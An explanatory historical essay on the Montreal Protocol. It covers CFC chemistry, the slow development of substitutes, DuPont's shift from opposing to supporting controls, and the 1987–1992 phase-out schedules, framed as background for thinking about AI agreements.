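# The Montreal Protocol's CFC phase-out before substitutes were proven, and what it suggests for AI agreements

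## CFCs, the ozone layer and the search for substitutes before 1985

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that protects the ozone layer by limiting the chemicals that destroy it. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were the standard fluids in refrigerators and many spray cans. In 1990 and 1992, the treaty's members agreed to end that use entirely. For many uses, nobody yet had a replacement that had passed safety tests and could be manufactured at a price customers would pay. The phase-out succeeded anyway, so it is an obvious case to study when asking whether governments could bind themselves to limits on artificial intelligence before anyone knows how to make the most capable systems safe. The value of the comparison depends partly on how close the substitutes were to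 being ready when governments made their commitments.

### What CFCs are and what industry did with them

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. It hardly reacts with anything, so it does not burn, corrode metal or, in ordinary use, poison people. Chemists at General Motors developed the first CFCs in the late 1920s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. CFCs were also cheap to make, and DuPont, the American chemical company that sold them as Freon, kept finding new markets for them. By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

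CFCs had five main uses. In aerosol cans, pressurized CFCs pushed out products such as deodorant and hairspray. In refrigerators and air conditioners, they absorbed heat as they evaporated and released it as they condensed. Foam makers used them to blow bubbles in plastic; the gas stayed in the bubbles of rigid insulating foam and provided much of the insulation, but it escaped from cushion foam. Electronics companies cleaned their products with CFC-113, a liquid solvent. Hospitals sterilized instruments with ethylene oxide, a flammable gas, which they mixed with CFC-12 to prevent explosions.

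Some of these users needed a CFC much more than others did. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), from a May 1986 meeting in Rome on how to control the chemicals, describes the alternatives for each use. Makers of rigid foam had no other gas that insulated as well. Companies that cleaned with CFC-113 could choose among half a dozen other solvents, most of which had health problems, but paid extra for CFC-113 because it combined so many good properties. Makers of spray cans had several options. Spray cans were by far the biggest use, accounting for about 70% of the world's CFCs in 1974, according to an estimate in *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013).

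### The 1974 hypothesis

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that does the most harm to living things at ground level. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sampled the air over the Atlantic and found CFCs in every sample. Nearly all the CFCs that industry had ever released seemed to still be in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would happen to them and published their answer in *Nature* in 1974.

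1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. They may last for 40 to 150 years, so they accumulate.
2. Air movements slowly carry them up into the stratosphere.
3. There they meet ultraviolet light that the ozone below would otherwise have filtered out. The light splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
4. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
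5. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine comes out of the last step unchanged and can start the cycle again. One atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before something removed it. Molina and Rowland estimated that if industry kept releasing a million tons of CFCs a year, the atmosphere would eventually lose 7 to 13% of its ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, and the best-understood result would be more skin cancer.

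CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they were inert, but their inertness also let them reach the stratosphere. It made delay risky too, because gas already released would keep rising for decades whatever governments did next. But in 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, and the case against them rested on laboratory chemistry and models of the atmosphere.

### Replacing chlorine with hydrogen

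Since chlorine does the damage, chemists looked for similar molecules with less of it. For example, CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in household refrigerators, has one carbon atom attached to two chlorines and two fluorines. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32.

| Compound | Formula | Hydrogen | Chlorine | Fluorine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
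| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade* explains how the compounds are numbered. The last digit is the number of fluorine atoms, and the digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one, so replacing a chlorine atom with a hydrogen atom raises the number by ten.

Reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere attack the hydrogen in an HCFC (hydrochlorofluorocarbon), so most of it breaks down before it gets high enough to harm ozone. The usual measure of this harm is ozone-depletion potential, the amount of ozone a tonne of a substance destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The treaty later put HCFC-22 at 0.055, about a twentieth of the value for CFC-11. An HFC (hydrofluorocarbon) has no chlorine and does not deplete ozone, though many HFCs are strong greenhouse gases.

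Adding hydrogen makes a molecule easier to break down but also easier to burn, and HFC-32 is mildly flammable. More generally, Falkner (2005) explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that CFCs were non-flammable and low in toxicity, while compounds that spared the ozone layer were usually more toxic or worked in fewer applications.

Dugoua (2023) points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that patents on HCFCs and HFCs go back to the 1930s. She calls the candidate substitutes new to the industry rather than new to the world. Newspapers and books still claim that substitutes were readily available before the treaty, but this was true only of their formulas.

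### From a formula to a product

A commercially proven substitute is a compound that has passed every stage from synthesis to sale. A company that wants to sell a new refrigerant first needs a synthesis route, a series of reactions with long-lasting catalysts that can produce the compound by the thousand tonnes. It has to test the compound on animals, for years if the worry is cancer. (In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to test new chemicals at their own expense before selling them.) It also has to build a plant, and Maxwell and Briscoe put the capital needed for each CFC substitute in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its customers then have to redesign compressors, seals and lubricants for the new fluid, unless it is a drop-in substitute, which works in existing equipment with little or no change. Finally, the company has to sell the compound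 at a price people will pay.

In 1980 HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b were the only candidate substitutes in production. The rest, including HFC-134a, which eventually replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars, had got no further than the laboratory. Companies made HCFC-142b on a small scale, but its physical properties were too different from those of the existing refrigerants. They already made HCFC-22 in large quantities. DuPont said in a position statement of September 1986 that HCFC-22, then called CFC-22, could replace more CFC-12 in refrigeration and air conditioning if somebody developed the equipment. Dugoua says instead that toxicity severely limited HCFC-22 outside foams. DuPont's account fits better with the Rome workshop, whose chairman listed wider use of HCFC-22 in refrigeration among the very promising ideas.

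By 1985 the search for substitutes had made hardly any progress. At a workshop in Rome in May 1986, a DuPont representative said the company had spent significant sums on compounds of this type other than HCFC-22, without success. Manufacture was the main technical problem. Four months later, DuPont estimated in a position statement that finishing toxicity tests, building plants and changing equipment would take roughly five years if the market or regulators supplied an incentive. Both statements can be true if the failure was partly due to a shelved budget. The toxicity work, at least, seems to have been held back more by a lack of will and money than by scientific difficulty. By Falkner's account, producers around the world set up a joint testing programme within months of the protocol's signing in 1987, having had none in the previous thirteen years.

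CFC users could also cut emissions without newly invented chemicals. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways to do so outside aerosols, including changes in working practice, control equipment and other chemicals. It identified nine that the United States could adopt without serious economic repercussions, which would have reduced emissions by about a third. These known methods made a moderate cut feasible in 1982, but they fell well short of a complete phase-out.

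### The aerosol ban of 1978

One large use of CFCs, as a propellant in spray cans, ended early, at least in North America and parts of Scandinavia. Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Competitors followed. In March 1978 three US agencies ordered an end to all "non-essential" CFC sprays, exempting certain medicines and insecticides. One of the agencies, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, had expected the measure to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the country each year. Companies had to stop making the products by 15 December 1978 and stop shipping them between states by 15 April 1979, according to *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a notice in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

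CFC releases from aerosols had already fallen by some 40% before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Manufacturers had switched to hand pumps or to hydrocarbon gases such as butane. Hydrocarbons were cheap but flammable, and an American participant at the Rome workshop mentioned serious incidents in filling plants and warehouses. An EPA official told the same workshop that the switch had saved $165 million. British and American delegates criticised the study behind that figure, and the workshop did not settle the matter. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) supports at least the claim that switching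 saved money, reporting that the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch.

Little research on new molecules followed the aerosol bans. Some participants at Rome remarked that countries with bans showed no sign of trying harder to find alternatives, and Dugoua finds few patents or scientific articles on the main CFC substitutes before 1987. Her evidence is weaker on this point than it looks, because the 14 compounds she tracks were candidates for foams, refrigeration and solvents, and an aerosol ban gave nobody a reason to patent those. The rough lesson is that banning a use that has a cheap alternative will produce a switch to that alternative, and that we can learn almost nothing from such a ban about uses without one.

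The ban may even have made the harder substitutions less likely. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, when aerosol demand collapsed, American producers had too many plants, so the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. A refrigerator maker in 1980 could therefore buy an excellent refrigerant cheaply. The chairman of the Rome session on technology observed that innovation closely followed the price of CFCs.

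### Why producers gave up around 1981

CFC producers had been looking for substitutes. DuPont spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and published its findings in 1980. It had identified several compounds that met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some uses, but not all. That same year, the EPA proposed extending CFC controls beyond aerosols, which would have created a market for such compounds.

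Then the prospect of controls faded. Industry fought the EPA's proposal, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for new environmental rules. Producers ended their programmes to find substitutes around 1981. Richard Heckert of DuPont later wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." The scientific case for controls also seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4%.

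Heckert had good reason to attribute the decision to the market rather than the company. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, links it to Reagan taking office. I think both explanations can be right, because the higher price of substitutes mattered only while customers could still buy CFCs, and after 1980 they could expect that to continue.

The sources give quite different figures for how much higher the price would have been, partly because they refer to different things.

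| Multiple of CFC cost or price | Date | What the figure refers to | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 | about 1981 | Producers' estimate of what substitutes would cost, when they ended research | Dugoua |
| 3 to 6 | May 1986 | DuPont's likely cost for new compounds other than HCFC-22, if it could solve the manufacturing problem | UNEP |
| 8 to 10 | May 1986 | The European chemical industry association's estimate for the same compounds | UNEP |
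| 5 to 10 | about 1986 | Projected selling price, relative to the cost of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Maxwell and Briscoe |
| 3 to 5 | 1987 | Production cost, as estimated by an expert team that the EPA convened | Andersen and colleagues |

The range of two to five is therefore the relevant one for the decision to stop. The range of five to ten dates from the middle of the decade, when DuPont was moving from opposing controls to supporting them. A selling price also has to cover profit and the cost of new plants as well as production. The European association, whose members were still resisting strict controls, gave the highest cost estimate. But nobody had a working process for most of these compounds, and the factories had not been built, so all five figures are guesses.

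Even the high price increases some people guessed at would have hurt some users far more than others. CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so a fivefold increase would have raised the price to at most $8.75 a kilogram. The cooling circuit of a household refrigerator holds only a few hundred grams, but a foam maker bought the gas by the tonne, and the same increase could decide whether the product was worth making.

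### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every southern spring since at least 1981. Instruments at several Antarctic stations had recorded a drop of about 20% in 1981, and a satellite had recorded low values in 1982. Japanese scientists had published a first report in 1984 without recognising what they had found. Andersen and colleagues add that the researchers most involved in ozone policy had not been watching the Antarctic data, because no one expected trouble there.

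The models had predicted a slow thinning over many decades, not a sudden seasonal loss over one continent, and Molina and Rowland had not foreseen the role of polar ice clouds in that loss. Farman blamed CFCs, in the paper and to the press, but he had no proof. Other scientists suggested natural explanations, such as a change in air circulation that brought ozone-poor air up from below, or nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is especially active. As late as September 1986, DuPont could point out that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over the previous 20 years. According to Dugoua, the hole was attributed to CFCs in March 1988, six months after governments had signed the treaty.

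## DuPont's move from opposing controls to supporting them

For twelve years, DuPont fought proposals to restrict CFCs. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and eighteen months later it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its position mattered more than any other company's because it was the largest producer and one of governments' best sources on how soon replacements could come. If DuPont already had a replacement when it changed sides, the treaty was much less risky than it looks.

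DuPont could afford to lose its CFC business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the world CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988. DuPont had about a quarter of it, or about $675 million, which was roughly 2% of the company's revenue. Falkner reports that CFCs made up only 0.5% of revenue at Hoechst, the largest German producer.

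### The 1975 pledge and the Alliance

In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont did not say what evidence would be reputable, or who would judge. About two weeks later, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense."

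Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry should help write environmental laws instead of fighting them all. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to back a bill that made companies pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. It was less accommodating about CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the ozone-depletion theory, while asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

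The journalist Eugene Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, writes that DuPont consistently challenged Rowland in the 1970s, and that Rowland thought this frightened other scientists away from the field. As late as 1982, a DuPont scientist argued in print that CFCs did not last long in the atmosphere. DuPont scientists later acknowledged that research had largely settled that question in the 1970s.

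When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond aerosols, DuPont took the lead in organising the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby was unusual because it represented both the few companies that made CFCs and the many that bought them, including small businesses in every congressional district. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island remembered "a parade of CFC users coming through" to tell him what he would do to their refrigeration businesses.

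Linden partly credits the Alliance with the collapse of congressional support for further limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance's lobbying was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. They are probably right about the early 1980s, since Anne Burford, who ran the EPA at the time, regarded ozone depletion as an unsubstantiated scare story and did not need to be persuaded against regulating.

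### The argument about growth

The Alliance and DuPont had more influence on forecasts of CFC sales. Predictions of ozone loss depended heavily on how fast the industry was assumed to grow. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that when modellers assumed growth of 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the projected damage to public health was 90% greater. With no growth, the predicted ozone loss looked small enough to leave time for more research.

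DuPont's representatives repeatedly said at meetings that the CFC market was "mature," and Robert Watson, an influential atmospheric scientist then at NASA, believed them. When the chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk at Columbia University that the market was expanding, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance on science told him that his figures, which came from the EPA and the RAND Corporation, were scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right. World production fell during the 1982 recession and then grew by roughly 7% a year, faster than the 4 to 5% that a trade journal had predicted in March 1983.

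In March 1986, frustrated EPA officials called the industry to a meeting and presented three independent studies that all showed production would keep growing without regulation. DuPont officials insist that they had not known this before. One of them, Anthony Vogelsberg, told Linden that anyone who smoothed the figures for 1980 to 1983 would see a flat market. That may excuse a mistake in 1983, but hardly one in 1985, especially since DuPont had helped set up the industry's system for reporting its own production. Watson later said that the company's people "were stating lies."

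### The review of June 1986 and the September statement

Three months after the meeting, two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence again. Joe Steed was environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired in the early 1980s. They used models similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, but assumed that CFC production would rise. Ozone fell significantly under almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

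DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position, then released a statement with a letter dated 26 September 1986 and signed by Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division. DuPont called for a protocol "to limit world-wide CFC emissions." It did not ask for a ban or even a reduction, and it repeated that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

DuPont reasoned that science could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and might take decades to do so, so limiting emissions in the meantime would be prudent. Until then it had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. Its statement explained that it had thought there was time to wait, partly because world production was not growing. It now admitted that production was back at the level of the mid-1970s, and accepted that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions reached three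 to five times their level at the time. At 7% growth a year, emissions would reach that range in 16 to 24 years.

DuPont also argued that only cooperation among countries would work, because of the trade involved. It asked the EPA to negotiate with a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and government agencies. The resulting consensus would guide American diplomats and provide the basis for any further domestic regulation "consistent with international agreements." Under that arrangement, DuPont would not have to fear American rules that didn't apply to its foreign competitors.

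DuPont said substitutes had not been commercialised because neither customers nor regulators had given anyone an incentive to do so. Its estimate that this would take roughly five years depended on somebody providing that incentive. The estimate did not cover every use of CFCs, and DuPont gave no prices.

The EPA and environmental groups nevertheless had the admission they wanted from the largest producer, that substitutes were possible. They pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. New compounds were five years from reaching the market in quantity, but a full transition would take longer because it also had to deal with refrigerators and air conditioners that people already owned. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the industry's main worry was that existing equipment would become obsolete.

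Even a limit that required no cuts could push the industry towards substitutes. If demand kept growing while supply could not, customers would doubt that they could get CFCs in future and would start looking for something else. Maxwell and Briscoe write that producers understood a global freeze as the first step towards giving up CFCs, though DuPont did not say so in public.

### From the treaty to the phase-out announcement

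The US government entered the treaty negotiations seeking far more than DuPont had endorsed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, it wanted a 95% reduction by the end of the century and got 50%. On the day governments adopted the treaty, DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte said the treaty did not need to impose cuts because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment." DuPont still supported the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the company preferred a diluted international agreement to stricter rules at home, and that its support depended on assurances from US officials that the terms would not favour European producers.

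That same day, 16 September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. As it crossed the edge, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply (C&EN, 1988). Since chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone, this was strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole. In November, a scientific conference confirmed the expedition's findings.

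Three US senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, refused in a letter of 4 March. He said that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." He added that nobody had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. This was already hard to defend for Antarctica, though the evidence for losses elsewhere was still weak.

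Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had organised to establish whether ozone had really declined, published its findings. Ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. The usual models had predicted such losses only well in the future, and nobody could explain the losses already observed or say how far they would go. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed advised Glas that the ozone layer would recover only if CFC production ended almost completely.

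Senior managers agreed in less than a week. On 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gave the turn of the century as the target date and urged governments to begin reassessing the treaty at once.

DuPont made its announcement without first consulting its allies. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that another producer would make the announcement if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get the credit. Customers who had lobbied beside DuPont for most of the decade now worried about finding CFCs to service billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

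### How other producers reacted

European producers had distrusted DuPont since 1986. They suspected that it had made a technical breakthrough and wanted governments to clear the market for it. In January 1987 they reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth.

European companies still sold CFCs for spray cans, while the American aerosol ban had cost US producers an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont therefore had a strong reason to want rules that applied to everyone, and its European rivals had a reason to keep things as they were. After talks in Vienna in February 1987, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, accused a few countries and some representatives of Europe's chemical industries of being content to let the negotiations drag on. A press report of his remarks is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric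 Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), a folder of White House papers. West Germany wanted a 50% cut, while Britain, home of the large producer ICI, was at the other extreme.

The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, but soon after the signing all the leading producers declared their support. The announcement of March 1988 did not impress ICI much. "It's been quite clear that ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around," said its representative Mike Harris. (Fully halogenated compounds contain no hydrogen.) Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out that December, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it brought its target forward to 1995, as did Solvay, the other German producer. Hoechst completed its phase-out in 1994, before any other chemical company.

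### The suspicion of a hidden lead

Business schools still teach DuPont's reversal as an open question. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a case study for managers, asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s and lists "enlightened self-interest" among the lessons to discuss. Writers have proposed four explanations for the reversal: new science, fear of stricter American rules, expected profit from more expensive chemicals, and a hidden technical lead. Fear of American rules best fits the company's 1986 decision, while the 1988 decision is best explained by new science. Profit made both decisions easier but does not explain their timing, and there is little evidence of a hidden lead in either year.

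The Europeans had good reason to be suspicious. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, it had money and good chemists, and a treaty would create a market for whatever it found. There were rumours in Washington too. In March 1987 the US Commerce Department complained that the EPA's plans relied on HFC-134a, a "mysterious substance" from an unknown source. But the EPA apparently said the source was not one of the five known producers, which would rule out DuPont.

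DuPont's statements about its progress suggest that it did not yet have a finished product. In September 1986 it expected substitutes in about five years. A year later Forte said five to seven. In March 1988, two days after the phase-out announcement, officials told the Los Angeles Times that replacements for key uses were at least five years away, so the expected date had slipped from about 1991 to 1993 or later. Steed said that HFC-134a looked good but "there aren't any guarantees." A promising replacement for the electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, before the two-year test was over.

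DuPont was fairly open about the direction of its research, though a company with a lead might talk down its progress to keep rivals calm. In a trade article from the summer of 1987, DuPont vice-president Elwood Blanchard said that the work had focused on compounds with very low potential for depleting ozone or warming the climate. A lawyer read the article out at a British trial, and McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994) reproduces it.

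DuPont's spending also suggests that it had not made a breakthrough. Forte said in September 1987 that the company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives. Linden gives the same sum for the late 1970s, whereas Falkner puts spending in that period at $70 million. Forte spoke for DuPont and had no obvious reason to understate its efforts, so the lower figure is more likely to be right. Even $70 million would have been small compared with the hundreds of millions needed to bring a single substitute to market. Falkner reports that DuPont revived the programme in 1986 but committed large sums only after the treaty, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. By then it expected to start making HFC-134a only several months before ICI, and few patents on the main substitutes date from before 1987. DuPont was probably ahead of its rivals, but not by enough to explain why it began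 supporting controls.

### New science and the threat of American rules

DuPont's officials said they had followed the science. Heckert recalled that the company had not hesitated once it had hard evidence. Another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the effect on the company's finances during the week of the 1988 decision. When Glas told his family about the decision, his children answered, "Dad, that's fantastic" (Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). Haas, who conducted more than thirty interviews, also gives much of the credit to scientists, arguing that a network of atmospheric researchers and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the US government.

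For 1988, the dates support the officials. On 4 March DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, on 15 March the panel reported, and within a week management had changed its mind. McFarland's place on the panel must have helped, because managers could ask their own employee whether the findings were sound. It also makes chairman Heckert's letter to the senators harder to understand, because McFarland presumably had some idea of the results by then, though he may not have been free to share them.

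Falkner objects that the panel neither proved that CFCs had caused the losses nor recommended a policy. DuPont could have gone on defending the treaty as a reasonable precaution, as most of its customers did. This is a good reason to think the science was not enough by itself. Maxwell and Briscoe go further and argue that managers had decided in 1986 to give up CFCs, and that the panel only sped up the process. But if that was already company policy, it is strange that the chairman refused to consider it on 4 March. More likely, DuPont expected to leave the business slowly, over decades, and the panel's report convinced it that it had to leave sooner.

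Science explains DuPont's 1986 shift less well. The company's statement that September did not mention the ozone hole and said that measurements still showed no lasting change in global ozone. DuPont had instead changed its view of how fast CFC production was growing, something others had been trying to tell it about for at least two years.

American regulation was a more pressing concern in 1986. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Chafee also had bills before the Senate, and in May 1987 Benedick told him that they had helped in the negotiations for a strong treaty. DuPont had already lost sales when the United States regulated alone. A worldwide limit with American rules tied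 to it was the best protection the company could hope for, and it asked for one in September 1986.

By March 1988 that pressure had eased. The EPA's proposed rules of December 1987 mirrored the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In September 1988, six months after DuPont committed to a phase-out, EPA head Lee Thomas first said that countries must go beyond the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) noted. DuPont probably did expect the panel's findings to bring faster deadlines, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, but in that case the science caused its fear of regulation.

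### Profit

Maxwell and Briscoe make the best case for a commercial motive. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals, difficult enough to make that few companies could compete, so producers could sell small volumes at high prices. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners could afford those prices but would pay them only if governments restricted CFCs. Glas said that regulating away most of a $3 billion market left "a tremendous market potential."

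Producers could also make money before they sold any substitutes. Forced cuts would make CFCs scarce and raise their price. EPA officials estimated that this would bring producers $7.2 billion in extra profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Congress later taxed some of those profits.

Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, added that patents no longer protected CFCs, while new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. They are easy to believe on this point, because the original patents dated from around 1930 and had expired decades earlier, so their expiry cannot explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

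DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it was still denying the need for cuts on the day governments adopted them. This is evidence against the profit explanation, since a company hoping to profit from substitutes would probably have been in a hurry to sell them. Maxwell and Briscoe cite no internal forecast of what the substitutes would earn, and they infer the motive largely from the structure of the market. The market also did not develop quite as DuPont planned, because electronics companies gave up CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, without waiting for DuPont to invent a replacement.

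Substitutes would also have been expensive specialty chemicals in 1980, yet DuPont spent that year organising the Alliance against the rules that would have created a market for them. By 1986, DuPont expected American controls whatever it did, and a treaty would impose limits on ICI and Atochem as well.

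## The phase-out schedules of 1987, 1990 and 1992

DuPont's five years was still only an estimate when governments began to set deadlines. They did so in Montreal in September 1987, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The original treaty is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London changes are in the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the Copenhagen changes are in UNEP's *Annex I* (1992).

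These schedules bound developed countries. They limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, to a percentage of its 1986 level. They limited production to the same percentages, but allowed producing countries an extra 10 or 15% of their 1986 level, mainly to supply developing countries. The treaty also covered halons, which are relatives of the CFCs that contain bromine and are used to put out fires.

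| Agreement | Substances | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level | Substitutes on the day of the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 16 September 1987 | CFCs | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | HCFC-22 and spray-can propellants on sale; DuPont expected other new compounds in five to seven years |
| Montreal | Halons | 100% from January 1992 | No equivalent chemical |
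| London, 29 June 1990 | CFCs | 50% from January 1995, 15% from January 1997, zero from January 2000 | New HCFCs and HFCs still in toxicity tests, with the first plants planned or under construction; several new ways to clean electronics |
| London | Halons | 100% from January 1992, 50% from January 1995, zero from January 2000 except for essential uses | No equivalent chemical; experts thought users could cut consumption by 50 to 60% by 1997 through conservation |
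| Copenhagen, November 1992 | CFCs | 25% from January 1994, zero from January 1996 except for essential uses | Electronics companies quickly giving up CFC-113; producers had scheduled the first large HFC-134a plants for about 1990; refrigeration only starting to change |
| Copenhagen | Halons | Zero from January 1994 except for essential uses | Still no equivalent chemical; users would depend on recycled halon |

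In 1987, industry thought it could manage the Montreal cuts, but Falkner reports that neither CFC producers nor their customers accepted that ending all use was technically or economically feasible. By the London meeting in 1990, the outlook for substitutes had improved. In 1988, the trade press did not expect anyone to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

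The 20% cut agreed in Montreal never took effect. In London, governments deleted the paragraph that contained it and set no other limit for 1993, so countries would only have had to stay at their 1986 levels until the end of 1994. Governments had committed to far larger cuts than in 1987, but had delayed the first one by eighteen months. Copenhagen then brought the first cut forward to 1994, when countries were limited to 25% of their 1986 levels.

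London's ban on CFCs also had no exceptions for developed countries. The agreement exempted essential uses of halons, but the parties did not add a similar exemption for CFCs until Copenhagen. In March 1989, President Bush had said that the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available", but the London text has no such condition. On paper, London was the boldest of the three agreements because it required zero consumption while the main new compounds were still being tested. However, the deadline was nearly ten years away, and governments could still change it if the tests went badly.

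Even the Montreal freeze required some cuts, because production kept growing after 1986. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), shows that American production of CFC-11 rose by 11% between 1986 and 1987, and that of CFC-12 by 14.3%. Halving production from its 1986 level therefore meant cutting it by about 55% from its 1987 level. The global effect would be smaller, since developing countries could keep increasing their use. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in February 1988 that world use of these two CFCs would fall by only 15 to 35% by 1999, even if every country joined.

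### The weighted basket

The treaty did not limit each chemical separately. It put five CFCs in one group and three halons in another, and limited the total for each group after weighting every substance by its ozone-depletion potential:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each substance × its ozone-depletion potential)

CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 each had an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0, CFC-113 had 0.8 and CFC-115 had 0.6. The halons had much higher potentials, 3.0 for halon-1211 and 10.0 for halon-1301. CFCs and halons were in separate groups, so a country could not make up for extra halon by using less CFC.

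Suppose a country used 100 kilotonnes of CFC-12 and 50 kilotonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Each tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes, so the country's weighted level was 140 kilotonnes, which it had to halve to 70.

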